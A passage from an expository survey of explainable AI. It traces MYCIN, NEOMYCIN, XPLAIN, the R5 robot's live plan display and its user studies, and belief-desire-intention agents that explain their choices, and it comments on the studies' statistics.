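Clancey had wanted to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, who need to learn how to approach a case as well as what to conclude. But the rules also obscured how MYCIN approached a case. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. So if a student asked why the program had brought up alcoholism before steroids, the reason was often that one rule had a lower number. Other orderings were deliberate, but nothing in the program distinguished them from the accidental ones.

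Clancey and Letsinger (1981), in *NEOMYCIN*, analyzed a typical rule that links alcoholism to meningitis caused by the bacterium *Diplococcus pneumoniae*. The rule has five conditions, and only the last, alcoholism, is the medical clue that the rule is about.

| Condition in MYCIN's rule | Unstated purpose | Where NEOMYCIN puts it |
|---|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis, and the meningitis is bacterial | Work from general diseases to specific ones | A classification of diseases, and a separate strategy for searching it |
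| Only circumstantial evidence is available | Give such evidence less weight when the laboratory has found an organism | Rules for weighing evidence |
| The patient is at least 17 | Avoid asking whether a child is an alcoholic | A screening rule |
| The patient is an alcoholic | Point to the bacterium | A rule linking the finding to the disease |

The programmers had repeated the principle about circumstantial evidence in 40 pairs of rules without stating it anywhere. NEOMYCIN, the redesigned program, kept such principles apart from the medical facts. Its diagnostic strategy consisted of tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and "metarules" that determined how to carry them out. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, counted 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which mentioned medicine. The program filled in the medical details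 during a consultation.

As a result, NEOMYCIN could explain its approach. When asked why it needed to know whether a patient had been in hospital recently, it replied that it was rounding out the diagnostic information by looking at her past medical history, and that it still had some general questions to ask. MYCIN could not have given this answer because it had no general strategy to report. NEOMYCIN could also give its reasons in abstract terms or apply them to the specific patient, and it replaced some of the programmers' jargon for medical users.

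Besides rewriting the rules, the team had to change MYCIN's rule interpreter, the part of the program that applied them, because it did not allow follow-up questions. MYCIN had also relied on the doctor to suspect meningitis. To teach students when to suspect it, a program had to start from symptoms such as a headache and consider other causes, including cancer and poisoning, so the team had to add new medical knowledge. Clancey reports that it took many hours with the people who had written the rules to work out what they had meant. Even then, some steps remained hidden in low-level functions for acquiring data and applying rules. Hasling and colleagues had to turn these into tasks and metarules before the program could explain them properly.

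NEOMYCIN made the strategy visible but did little to justify its rules. When a user asked the reason for a question about fever, the program's explanation was that it was checking for an infection and that fever is strongly associated with infection. That explains why the question came up, but not why infections cause fevers. Clancey and Letsinger list justifications for rules among NEOMYCIN's features, but two years later Clancey compared it with several other systems and wrote that none of them represented the causal models or statistics that supported their rules.

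### XPLAIN: writing the program and keeping the reasons

William Swartout worked at MIT on how an expert system could justify its advice. His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which helped doctors set doses of the heart drug digitalis. The drug is difficult to use because a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others.

An earlier version of the advisor explained itself by translating its own code into English. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) shows the program's output for a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disease. The program reported adding myxedema to one list, removing it from another, and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this was bookkeeping, and the program did not state plainly that it was going to reduce the dose or give a medical reason for doing so. Swartout compares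 such a program to someone who bakes a successful cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

The programmer had used medical reasons when writing the advisor but left them out because it ran perfectly well without them. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes a way to keep them, which was to have another program write the advisor and record how it did so. XPLAIN, as he called the system, started from two bodies of knowledge:

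- The domain model held facts about cause and effect. Too little potassium in the blood, or too much calcium, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. So does too much digitalis. The result can be ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.
- The domain principles were general methods for doing things. One of them, put in plain words, was to look for any finding that causes the same danger as too much of the drug, and to reduce the dose if the patient has it. This principle did not mention digitalis, potassium or calcium.

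XPLAIN started with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals, including anticipating poisoning. It found the principle above, searched the domain model for findings that matched it, and identified several, including low potassium and high calcium. It then wrote code to check for each one.

XPLAIN also had to determine what the advisor should do if a patient had both conditions. It checked the domain model to confirm that neither condition caused the other and that their effects were additive, so it could apply the two reductions one after the other. It also required each reduction to multiply the dose by a number below one, because repeated subtraction might have produced a negative dose. XPLAIN recorded all these steps in a tree called the refinement structure, which ran from the most general goal down to individual operations.

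A doctor who asked why the advisor had asked for the potassium level received an answer drawn from this tree. The advisor was checking for a risk of digitalis poisoning. Low potassium and extra digitalis both make the heart more prone to the same dangerous change, so the advisor would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the doctor then asked the same question about calcium, the answer was shorter and pointed out the parallel with potassium. The builders could also mark steps as relevant only to programmers, which kept bookkeeping steps out of the explanations given to doctors.

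Attaching a prewritten paragraph to each step would have been simpler, but Swartout objects that people can change the code and forget to update the text, leaving an explanation that no longer matches what the program does. XPLAIN avoided this by deriving the program and its explanation from the same source. Its justifications still went no deeper than the domain model. XPLAIN could not explain why low potassium affects the heart in this way, and a false causal link in the model would have produced a faulty advisor along with fluent justifications for its errors.

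### What this demanded of the builders

To use XPLAIN, the builders had to write down the medical facts separately from the methods for acting on them, state those methods in general terms, and express both in a formal language the program could match. Swartout first planned to write the refinement structure by hand because he feared that getting a computer to write the advisor would be too hard. He found that the main difficulty was representing the knowledge. Once the knowledge was in a form good enough to support explanations, generating the program took relatively little extra effort.

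He also considered working backwards from a finished program to the reasons behind it. This might work even for programs that nobody had designed to be explained. But it would need much the same medical knowledge, and the code might fit more than one set of reasons.

XPLAIN rebuilt only part of the advisor. The missing routines included those for judging whether the patient had improved and for modelling how the body gets rid of the drug. Swartout expected the missing routines to take a fair amount of programming but raise no major conceptual problems. Builders could write some parts by hand, but XPLAIN could explain those parts only by translating their code, as before.

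The extra work did expose a medical mistake. The old advisor had treated myxedema as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis. Myxedema did not meet XPLAIN's conditions for combining reductions, so the researchers went back to the medical literature. They found that myxedema slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys, so it builds up in the body, and that the advisor should handle myxedema differently.

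Both projects show that a program can run correctly without the knowledge needed to justify it. Recording a program as it runs is the obvious first step in showing users its decisions, but it captures only what the program contains. If a care robot has a rule against bringing a tablet more than two hours late, its log can show that the rule applied, but not that the rule exists to keep two doses from falling too close together, unless somebody put that reason in. The makers have to collect such reasons at design time, while someone still knows them. In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore blame the omission of such reasons for making expert systems hard to maintain.

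Clancey warned that this may turn experts into taxonomists of their own knowledge, and that they may need considerable help with the job. Looking back in 1993, he preferred to treat a justification as a design rationale, a record of why people chose this version of a rule and what was wrong with the last one. He no longer regarded it as objective proof that the rule is right, because new arguments for or against a rule can always arise as circumstances change. A doctor can still use such a rationale to decide when a rule does not fit the patient.

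### Little evidence from users

*Explanation as a Topic*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN project, reports a survey in which 200 physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a clinical advice program. The survey did not measure whether explanations helped them.

Researchers did little to test whether these explanations helped people. Hasling and colleagues mention trials of NEOMYCIN in one sentence, without figures, and conclude that people need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate an explanation of strategy. In 1979, before building XPLAIN, Swartout recorded medical students and fellows as they used the old advisor and asked questions aloud, which he answered himself. He did not formally analyse the recordings, and his 1983 paper reports no test of whether XPLAIN's answers improved anyone's understanding or decisions.

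The recordings did reveal a need that XPLAIN left unmet. Some people asked how the advisor calculated something, and others wanted a justification, but a third group did not understand the advisor's questions. One person, asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable, wondered whether "stable" could include function that was abnormal but not changing, which it could. Someone who guessed otherwise would have given the advisor a wrong answer, and a sound justification of the resulting dose would not have revealed the misunderstanding.

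## The R5 robot: showing a reactive plan as it runs

MYCIN and XPLAIN's advisor paused for users to type, which gave them a chance to ask for a reason. A moving robot, however, may have made several more decisions by the time someone has asked why it turned left. Bryson's group at Bath therefore tried to show the decisions of its small tracked robot, R5, as the robot made them, and then measured whether this helped people understand the robot.

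R5's task is to search a space for people, as a robot might after a building collapses. It consists of cheap parts around an Arduino, a hobbyist circuit board with a very small computer. Infrared sensors at its corners detect nearby obstacles. Its moving head carries an ultrasonic range-finder and a body-heat sensor, and it has a coloured headlight for signalling.

### Behaviour Oriented Design and its plans

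R5's software follows Behaviour Oriented Design, which Bryson set out in her 2001 doctoral thesis. The method divides an agent into a library of behaviour modules, which do the sensing and moving, and a plan that determines when to use them. A program called a planner reads the plan and chooses which modules to use. R5's planner, Instinct, can run a different agent if given another plan and library.

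Bryson's reactive plans were meant to improve on two earlier ways of controlling robots, which Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson (2019) describe in *Instinct*. Early robots such as Shakey modelled the world and worked out a plan before acting, which was too slow if the surroundings changed in the meantime. Rodney Brooks's robots of the 1990s reacted at once, but in their original form they could not concentrate on a goal or carry out a complex sequence. Bryson borrowed from biologists' studies of how animals such as sticklebacks and gulls choose between activities. Her plans have a fixed structure, which allows long sequences, but the planner returns to the top of the plan several times a second.

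The top level of the plan contains the prioritised goals, which Bryson calls drives. Each drive has a releasing condition, usually something the sensors can check. On every cycle the planner gives control to the highest-priority drive whose condition holds.

Below the drives are three kinds of smaller part:

- An action is a single thing the robot can do, such as stopping or starting a turn.
- An action pattern is a fixed sequence of actions with no checks in between, like a reflex.
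- A competence is a small plan of its own. Each of its steps has a priority, a condition and a limit on retries, and the planner runs the highest-priority step that it can.

A competence for the medicine robot might have three steps. The highest is handing over the tablet, which requires the robot to be holding it and to be next to the woman. The next is driving to her, which requires only that the robot is holding the tablet. The lowest is picking the tablet up. If the robot drops the tablet on the way, the conditions for the two higher steps no longer hold, so the planner returns to the lowest step without anyone having written a separate instruction for dropped tablets.

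Some actions take longer than a planning cycle. These return an in-progress status, and the planner keeps checking the drives while they run, so a more urgent drive can interrupt a movement before it finishes.

Priorities can also change over time. Wortham and colleagues give the example of a drive to recharge the battery, which might have medium priority at 50% charge and the highest priority at 10%. A drive like this could have kept the medicine robot on its dock at two o'clock, and a display of its drives would have shown the woman that it was recharging.

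### Six drives and a person by the wall

R5's plan has six drives, which Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, list from the highest priority to the lowest.

| Drive | When its condition holds | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Close to an obstacle, and not busy confirming a human | Shuts down for a fixed time to save battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, as when the robot is jammed | Stops, signals for help and waits |
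| Moving So Look | The robot is moving but its head is not scanning | Starts scanning for obstacles |
| Detect Human | Far enough from the last confirmed human, near an obstacle, and sensing heat | Moves and flashes coloured lights |
| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors pick up a nearby obstacle | Reverses a little and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | Whenever the robot is not sleeping | Drives around, adjusting its speed and steering to avoid obstacles |

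Sleep is a special case because its priority starts very low and rises steadily until the robot has slept.

Suppose R5 is crossing its pen towards a wall where a person is standing:

1. Roam has control. On the display, the box labelled "Roam" is glowing because the planner has used it repeatedly.
2. The range-finder registers the wall and the heat sensor responds to the person. R5 has also travelled far enough since it last confirmed a human, so the whole condition for Detect Human now holds.
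3. On the next cycle the planner compares the drives. Sleep's condition may hold too, because the robot is near an obstacle, but its priority is still low if R5 slept recently. The motors are not straining and the head is already scanning. Detect Human outranks the remaining two drives and takes control.
4. The "Detect Human" box flashes, and "Roam" begins to dim. R5 moves about and flashes its lights to encourage the person to move in front of it.
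5. If the person does so, the heat sensor keeps responding and R5 counts a human as confirmed. The condition for Detect Human no longer holds, so Roam takes over again.

A viewer watching only the robot would see it stop near a wall, shuffle and flash its lights. With the display, the viewer could connect that behaviour to a search for people.

### From the planner to the screen

Getting this information to a viewer took four pieces of engineering. The first was to add callbacks to the planner, functions that it runs when a particular kind of event occurs. Instinct has six. Five report that a part of the plan has started, succeeded, failed, caused an error or is still in progress, and the sixth reports that the planner has checked a sensor.

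R5 sends these reports as text over a wireless link to a second program, the Instinct Server, on another computer. The server replaces the numbers that identify parts of the plan with their names and saves everything to disk. A program called ABOD3 then draws the plan as a branching diagram and lights up its parts. ABOD3 can read the live feed. It can also replay a saved log alongside a video, because the robot stamps each event with the time in milliseconds.

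The server adds the names, which are kept off the robot because R5 has only 8 kilobytes of working memory. Instinct uses a single byte for each identifying number, which limits a plan on R5 to 255 parts but lets a plan of that size fit in memory. In a later release of the planner's open-source code, Wortham (2016) added a way to store names next to the numbers.

Reporting everything slows the planner down. Wortham and colleagues could sustain 20 planning cycles a second with every part of the plan reporting every event, and up to 40 with less reporting. They generally ran R5 at eight cycles a second, so the planner was fast enough even with full reporting. They do not say how much memory the callbacks use or how long the planner took to write.

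The feed took little work to build because the plan already consisted of named parts. R5's designers draw its plan as a diagram and name each box to keep track of it, and the display reuses those names as labels. The programmers also wrote the callbacks only once, in the planner, and the display could then show any new plan without further programming. MYCIN's builders had saved work in a similar way by writing English templates for the building blocks of its rules.

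With general programming languages, Theodorou and colleagues write, "additional work is needed to expose and represent information". In ordinary code, the decision to back away from a wall might depend on a few conditions among thousands of lines. A programmer would have to find them, add an instruction to report the result and word the report so that a user could understand it.

The developers also wanted the feed for their own use. In *Robot transparency* (2017), Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson note that designers, too, have difficulty working out their robots' behaviour by watching them. R5 sometimes ran into an obstacle it should have avoided, and its designers could not easily reproduce the fault. When they watched the robot and the trace together, they soon found that two drives were interfering with each other. They designed and debugged the whole plan within a week.

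The wireless link also carries commands to the robot, including ones that change its plan while it runs. This is convenient in a laboratory, but in a household product the link would need protection against anyone who wanted to alter the robot's behaviour.

### Condensing the feed

The full feed is too fast for a viewer to follow. The planner runs eight cycles a second, and in each cycle it may check several drives and the parts beneath them, which adds up to thousands of calls a minute.

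ABOD3 condenses this stream in two ways. The flashing parts of the plan glow more brightly the more often the planner calls them, then fade over a period that the user can set, so a viewer can see what the robot has done over the last few seconds as well as what it is doing now. It also lets users hide the lower branches of the plan. For the experiments, the researchers hid most of these and showed mainly the six drives.

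*Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction* gives some support for brief, immediate information. It recruited 85 participants for a study of a robot that folded and moved clothes. Short explanations in real time scored highest for transparency, followed by detailed explanations given when the robot changed its plan. These scores apply to the explanations in that study, and a diagram of flashing boxes might not do as well.

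Hiding the branches also hides the steps between a goal and the robot's movements. Someone who sees "Emergency Avoid" light up cannot tell whether R5 is reversing or turning. The viewer may also need to see the releasing condition. If "Detect Human" lights up while R5 is beside an empty wall, a developer can open the plan and look for a false heat reading, but someone who sees only the drives may think the robot has detected a person.

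The labels can mislead people even when the display is working properly. The designers named one routine "Detect Human", but it responds to heat, so a dog would trigger it just as a person would. Wortham and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a particularly accurate way to detect people. The label describes what the designers wanted the routine to do, and a viewer could easily assume the robot can do it.

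Even with every branch open, the plan leaves out some information. R5 sleeps only near an obstacle because it could trip someone if it slept in the middle of a room. The plan includes this condition but not the reason for it, just as MYCIN's tetracycline rule didn't mention that the drug damages children's teeth.

The plan also covers only the choice between behaviours, and Wortham and colleagues point out that the modules beneath it can be complicated too. If a neural network did the detecting, the display would still show "Detect Human" but not how the network had recognised a person. The medicine robot's mistake over the peppermint would have occurred in a module of this kind, while its drives would have shown a completed dose and a return to normal.

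### Two experiments with the display

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson tested the display first on video and then with the robot present. Participants in both studies were observers with no training with R5 and no task to do with it. The researchers were interested in unplanned encounters, where someone comes across a robot and has to make sense of it.

The online study used a video of about five minutes in which R5 moved around a pen containing various objects and interacted with a researcher. The researchers divided 45 people into two groups, matching them as closely as possible and giving priority to the number of programmers and the balance of men and women. One group watched the plain video, and the other watched it with the ABOD3 display running in sync with the robot.

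The live study took place over three days at a science centre in Bristol. Visitors sat by the pen for at least three minutes and then filled in a paper questionnaire. A large monitor showed the plan during some periods, and the researchers switched it off during others. The results cover 55 adults.

Participants described in their own words what the robot's task was, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the person in the pen was doing. A researcher gave each answer two points if it was right, one if partly right and zero if wrong or missing.

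| | Video only | Video with display | Live only | Live with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Mean accuracy, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy | 1.42 | 2.08 | 1.40 | 2.10 |
| Said they understood the robot's aim | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Mean rating of its intelligence, 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

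The display raised accuracy by 1.53 points on video and 1.63 points live, which are large effects for a diagram that nobody had explained to the participants. The pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, is about 1.79 points for the video study and 1.78 for the live one. Dividing the gains by these figures gives effect sizes of about 0.86 and 0.92. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person with the display would outscore a random person without it nearly three times in four.

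Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps. If the display made no difference, gaps at least this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred studies like the video one (p = 0.0065) and about one in eight hundred like the live one (p = 0.0013).

In their 2016 account of the video study, Wortham and colleagues gave an effect size of 0.53, which does not fit the means and standard deviations printed with it. For the live study, the 2017 paper gives 55 degrees of freedom for the main test. The correct figure is 53, two less than the number of participants, and the correction hardly changes the result.

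The scoring has a more awkward problem. The question "why does the robot stop every so often" was meant to be about Sleep, but most people in the video study thought it meant the short pauses in which R5 scanned its surroundings. The researchers dropped it, leaving three questions and a maximum of six points. For the live study, they added "when all its lights go out" to the question. Six people answered it correctly, and the researchers included it in the analysis. Four questions should make the maximum eight, yet the paper still reports scores out of six. If the maximum was eight, the live group with the display averaged 44% of the available points instead of 59%, though the gap between the groups in points would be the same.

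Only one researcher marked the answers, so nobody could check whether a second person would have agreed. That researcher did not know which group each answer came from, although wording taken from the display might have revealed it.

The live groups also differed a little. Visitors without the display were eight years older on average, and fewer of them had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (five, compared with nine in the other group). These differences could explain part of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it, because the better-matched video groups produced almost the same result.

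### What people still got wrong

People scored an average of about three and a half points out of six, so they still misunderstood a lot. Scores also varied more among people who had the display, which suggests that it helped some a great deal and others hardly at all.

Some of the strangest answers came from people with technical degrees who had watched the video with the display. One thought R5 was making a 3D map and might be about to throw something into a bucket. Another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. ABOD3 highlighted "Sleep" each time R5 went still with its lights off, but only one person in that group realized it was sleeping.

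Wortham and colleagues suggest that people without an accurate model build a plausible story from their surroundings and what they already know about robots. The bucket and the picture were both in view. A label on a screen does not always seem to replace such a story, perhaps because viewers have to connect the label with the movement themselves.

The improvement may be narrower than it appears from the scores. A participant could partly describe R5's task by reading "Detect Human" off the screen, and the visitors in Bristol could keep watching while they wrote. The display is meant to provide that information, but the experiments did not ask people to predict R5's next move or decide whether to rely on it, which would show whether they had a usable mental model.

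People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the robot. Of those who watched the plain video, 68% said they understood what the robot was trying to do, but the group earned less than a third of the available points. In Bristol, the display raised the share who said they understood from half to 89%. Accuracy also rose, so some of the extra confidence was justified, but many people who felt they understood R5 must still have been wrong about parts of its behaviour.

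### A robot that mutters

A screen is of little use to someone who is across the room, busy with their hands or unable to see it. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had a robot announce its choices of behaviour aloud as it ran its plan. In their initial experiments, the speech improved people's understanding about as much as the visual display had. It had no significant effect on their emotional response, though it may have made them feel slightly more positive.

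Speech has to leave out more than a diagram does, because people can follow only one phrase at a time. Someone looking at six boxes can see at a glance that "Roam" is fading as "Detect Human" comes on, but a listener has to remember what the robot announced a moment ago.

In his doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds* (2018), Wortham reports that people who watched a robot on video were much more confident that they understood it when it talked. He concludes that a talking robot might deceive us more easily than a silent one. R5's reports came from the plan that controlled it, but another robot could speak just as convincingly even if its words had no connection to what controlled it.

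The thesis also covers experiments with larger, international groups of online participants. Both the display and the speech improved accuracy, but average accuracy did not exceed 59% in any experiment.

### The plan on a phone

ABOD3 needs a computer and a monitor, which few people would set up beside a household robot. Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues therefore built ABOD3-AR, an Android app that draws the plan next to the robot in the phone's camera view (*Improving Robot Transparency*, 2019). The user marks the robot with a yellow rectangle, and the app tracks the robot as it moves around the frame. The drives appear in order of priority. Tapping one opens the branch beneath it and hides the other drives to save space.

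The feed from R5 already existed, and the team could reuse code from ABOD3. Most of the new difficulty was in making a phone track a moving robot. One tracking method, which learned to correct its own mistakes, used so much memory that the app would crash on older phones. The team chose a lighter method that works on low-resolution greyscale images.

They tested the app over five days with 45 people, most of whom had no technical background. As before, people watched R5 in a small pen, some with the app and some without. The paper is inconsistent about which group had the app. It is Group 1 in the description of the method but Group 2 throughout the results, and Group 2's answers, such as "trying to detect humans", support the latter.

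On scales from 1 to 5, people with the app rated R5 as more alive (3.27 against 2.39), livelier (4.14 against 3.30) and friendlier (3.77 against 3.17). More of them would trust a robot like it in their home (17 out of 20 against 11 out of 20). Rotsidis and colleagues report this difference in trust as significant (p = 0.038), but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the result is only suggestive.

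It is also unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. Rotsidis and colleagues suggest that app users could tell that R5 had no equipment for recording them, but one wrote that the robot was "occasionally taking pictures". They conclude that the app improved understanding, but they did not score the written answers for accuracy and published only a sample. Without such scores, the study cannot show whether trust rose because people understood the robot or because they enjoyed using the app.

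A later experiment came closer to testing whether people could use what they were shown. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a phone app that overlaid a robot's goals, planned routes and safety zones on the user's view of the scene. People became significantly better at anticipating the robot's behaviour and spotting possible hazards. A planned route may help more than the name of a drive because it shows where the robot is about to go.

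### Did the display make R5 look like a mind?

When people watched R5 on video, 65% of those who saw the plan display said the robot was thinking, compared with 36% of those who didn't, although the two groups rated its intelligence almost equally. The Bath researchers had expected people who saw the plan to use fewer words that suit a human mind, not more. The result suggests that such a display may not satisfy the UK principle that a robot's machine nature should be transparent.

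Wortham and colleagues suggest that people assume moving around a room is easy and are surprised by how many steps the robot goes through. The question may also have been too vague. Someone who watches R5 switch between goals might reasonably call that thinking without supposing that it has experiences or feelings, while another person might use "thinking" to mean that it does.

The evidence for the effect is thin. The video result was at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050). The gap was much smaller in Bristol and could easily have been chance (p = 0.50). In the phone study, about half of each group said the robot was thinking.

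The ratings of "alive" and "lively" from the phone study are harder to dismiss. Rotsidis and colleagues point out that the planner keeps choosing actions when R5 looks stuck, so the display makes a motionless robot look busy. But several people without the app called R5 "he", and none of the app users did. The display may have made the robot seem more active without making it seem more like a person.

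A humanoid robot might produce a stronger effect. *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots* (Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study with Pepper, which has a head, arms and a face. The preliminary findings suggest that people may attribute more agency to the robot when it displays its goals.

R5's appearance also affected how people judged and understood it. Wortham fitted a robot with a simple cover that made it look like a bee, and people found it more intelligent and more likeable than a machine-like version that behaved almost identically. They also understood the bee somewhat better, perhaps because they watched it more closely. But the cover drew their attention away from the transparency measures, which then did less to improve their understanding.

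## Agents that explain themselves by goals and plans

R5's display showed which drive had control, but viewers had to work out why. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent can give the reason in words, because its software stores what it takes to be true and what it is trying to achieve. The design's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people form and carry out intentions.

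### Beliefs, goals and plans

In a BDI agent, beliefs are stored information about the world and the agent itself. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the states of affairs the agent aims for, and intentions are the ones it has committed to pursuing. In most BDI systems, programmers write the plans in advance and the agent only chooses between them.

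The goals and plans form a tree, with a general goal at the top, subgoals below it, and actions at the ends of the branches. Some goals require the agent to complete every branch, sometimes in a fixed order. Others have alternative branches, and the agent may choose one only if it believes that branch's condition holds. Actions can also have preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform the action, and postconditions, which hold afterwards.

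The medicine robot might have a goal called "deal with the two o'clock dose", with two alternatives: bring the tablet if the woman has not taken it, or wait for the next round if she has. After the peppermint, the robot would wrongly believe that she had taken the tablet. If someone asked why it stayed on its dock, it would give that belief as the reason. It would not mention the camera unless the programmers had also stored where each belief came from.

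According to Sado and colleagues, such an agent usually answers questions afterwards. A log records its past beliefs, goals and actions, and a program selects from the log when someone asks for an explanation. Programmers already used such questions to find faults. *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) adapts earlier work on debugging agent programs so that a robot's end users can ask such questions too.

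### Why Jo went to the coffee shop

*Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, works through an example about Jo, an academic who is visiting another university and needs coffee. Jo plays the part of the agent and has three options.

| Option | Condition | Quality | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in the kitchen | A staff card is available | Bad | Free |
| Pod machine in Ann's office | Ann is in | Good | Free |
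| Coffee shop | Jo has money | Very good | High |

Each option also carries its distance from wherever Jo is. Quality matters most to Jo, then price, then distance.

Suppose that Ann is out, a staff card is available and Jo has money. Jo walks to the shop, and somebody asks why. The program finds "go to the shop" in the tree and assembles an answer:

1. The goal directly above the action is to get coffee from the shop, so this goes into the answer. The program skips the goal above that, getting coffee, because it is less informative.
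2. The shop was possible because Jo had money.
3. Ann's office was impossible because Ann was out.
4. The kitchen was possible, but Jo did not choose it. The program therefore reports that Jo preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.
5. A later action depended on this one, since Jo had to be at the shop to get coffee there.

If Jo had set out for Ann's office and found that Ann had just left for a meeting, the answer would also include the failed attempt.

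The preference in step 4 is what the psychologist Bertram Malle calls a "valuing", a positive or negative attitude towards an action or its outcome. Malle argues that people explain deliberate actions by beliefs, desires and valuings. Winikoff and colleagues chose the same three so that the explanations would be familiar. In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues had already used values to determine which plan a BDI agent selects.

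Another program turns these reasons into English. If Jo had gone to the kitchen, for example, it could produce a sentence explaining that Jo accepted poorer coffee because it was cheaper and closer, although quality mattered most. That sentence would tell the listener what Jo gave up, but some others omit the drawback. When quality and price matter equally and the shop is nearby, the program's sentence gives the shop's better quality and distance as reasons but leaves out that it is the most expensive of the three.

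### What the designer has to add

A BDI agent needs most of its tree to act, but it doesn't need the valuings, because an agent that always took the first available option would run without them. Before the program can explain Jo's choice, a designer has to rate every option for quality, price and distance, and rank these concerns by importance. As with MYCIN's tetracycline rule, the program cannot explain why the shop's coffee is better unless somebody stores that reason as well.

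The designer must also record correctly how the agent chooses. In step 4 the program inferred a preference because the kitchen was available and Jo went elsewhere. If an agent simply tried its options in the order someone typed them, the same inference would produce a preference that played no part in the choice. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) has a separate label for goals whose options the agent considers in a fixed order, and explanations of those choices mention no preferences. If the designer used the wrong label, the explanation would be fluent but unfaithful to how the agent chose.

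In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, Harbers, Broekens and colleagues show that two differently shaped trees can produce identical behaviour but different explanations. Suppose an agent cycles to a shop to buy ingredients. If its tree contains a subgoal "go to the shop", with cycling and driving as the alternatives, an explanation based on the nearest goal is that the agent cycled to the shop because it wanted to go to the shop. For choices like this, Harbers and colleagues recommend using the goal one level higher, which here is buying ingredients. They also suggest adding beliefs that are always true, which don't affect what the agent does but add useful background to its explanations.

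A designer could avoid some of this by writing the explanations separately. In their slides *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues write that explanations taken straight from the agent's beliefs and goals need no further modelling but may be poor, while adding knowledge allows finer control but takes more work. Swartout's worry that prewritten text will fall out of date applies here too. *AgentSpeaX*, a 2026 paper, criticises several earlier methods for relying on explanatory machinery that runs alongside the agent and does not draw directly on its execution.

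The everyday vocabulary may also mislead users. When a robot says "I prefer good coffee," its preference is a rating that a designer entered, not one the robot formed by tasting coffee. People who already suspected that R5 thinks might take such a sentence literally. "My settings rank quality above price" would be more accurate, but none of the studies described below compared the two wordings.

### Which explanations people preferred

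Harbers and colleagues were building virtual characters for training exercises, where trainees need to understand why a colleague or opponent acted as it did. They asked eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy to play through a simulated ship fire and then explain 12 of the characters' actions in a way that would help trainees. The instructors wrote 88 explanations, each with only one or two reasons, and the researchers could classify every reason as a belief or a goal.

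When the instructors chose between ready-made explanations, they mostly picked goals. Thirty people who knew how to make pancakes also tended to rate goals above beliefs as explanations of a virtual cook's actions. But 20 people who were new to firefighting often preferred beliefs. They chose the belief directly behind an action 85% of the time when the action was one of several alternatives, and 97% of the time when it depended on a special condition.

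Harbers and colleagues suggest that newcomers can often infer an agent's goals but cannot easily guess its beliefs. The groups judged different tasks and different mixtures of actions, so expertise may not be the whole explanation. Still, the suggestion fits the medicine robot. The woman knows that the robot is there to bring her tablets, but she doesn't know which belief it acted on at two o'clock.

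The researchers recommend giving the nearest belief and the nearest goal together. The pancake makers did not find single reasons very useful, and their highest average rating was 3.4 out of 5. The paper describes the best ratings for each type of action as above an average of 2.5, but the midpoint of a 1-to-5 scale is 3, and the best rating for actions in a fixed sequence was only 2.9.

Those studies left out valuings. Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people, recruited online, to rank five explanations of a coffee choice. The two ranked highest were one that combined beliefs with a valuing and one that compared the chosen coffee with each alternative, for instance as "better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop".

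*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) tested the idea on an agent more like a modern assistant. Participants imagined that SAM, a program on their phone, had bought them a bus ticket home without asking, although they usually walked or cycled. The fullest explanation included the facts that no bicycle was available and that the bus was quicker than walking. SAM treated speed as the most important factor for its owner.

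Including a valuing in an explanation multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by about 11. Beliefs a little more than doubled the odds, and desires raised them by about 70%. Statements of what an action was for, such as needing a ticket in order to take the bus, reduced the odds by about two-thirds. But only one of the five explanations contained such a statement, and that explanation was also the longest, so people may have been reacting to its length. People most preferred the explanation that gave only beliefs and a valuing.

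SAM's valuing is also useful in practice because it exposes an assumption about the owner. An owner who walks home for the exercise can see at once what to correct. But these surveys recorded which explanations people liked, and participants didn't have to use them to make any decisions.

### Answering "instead of what?"

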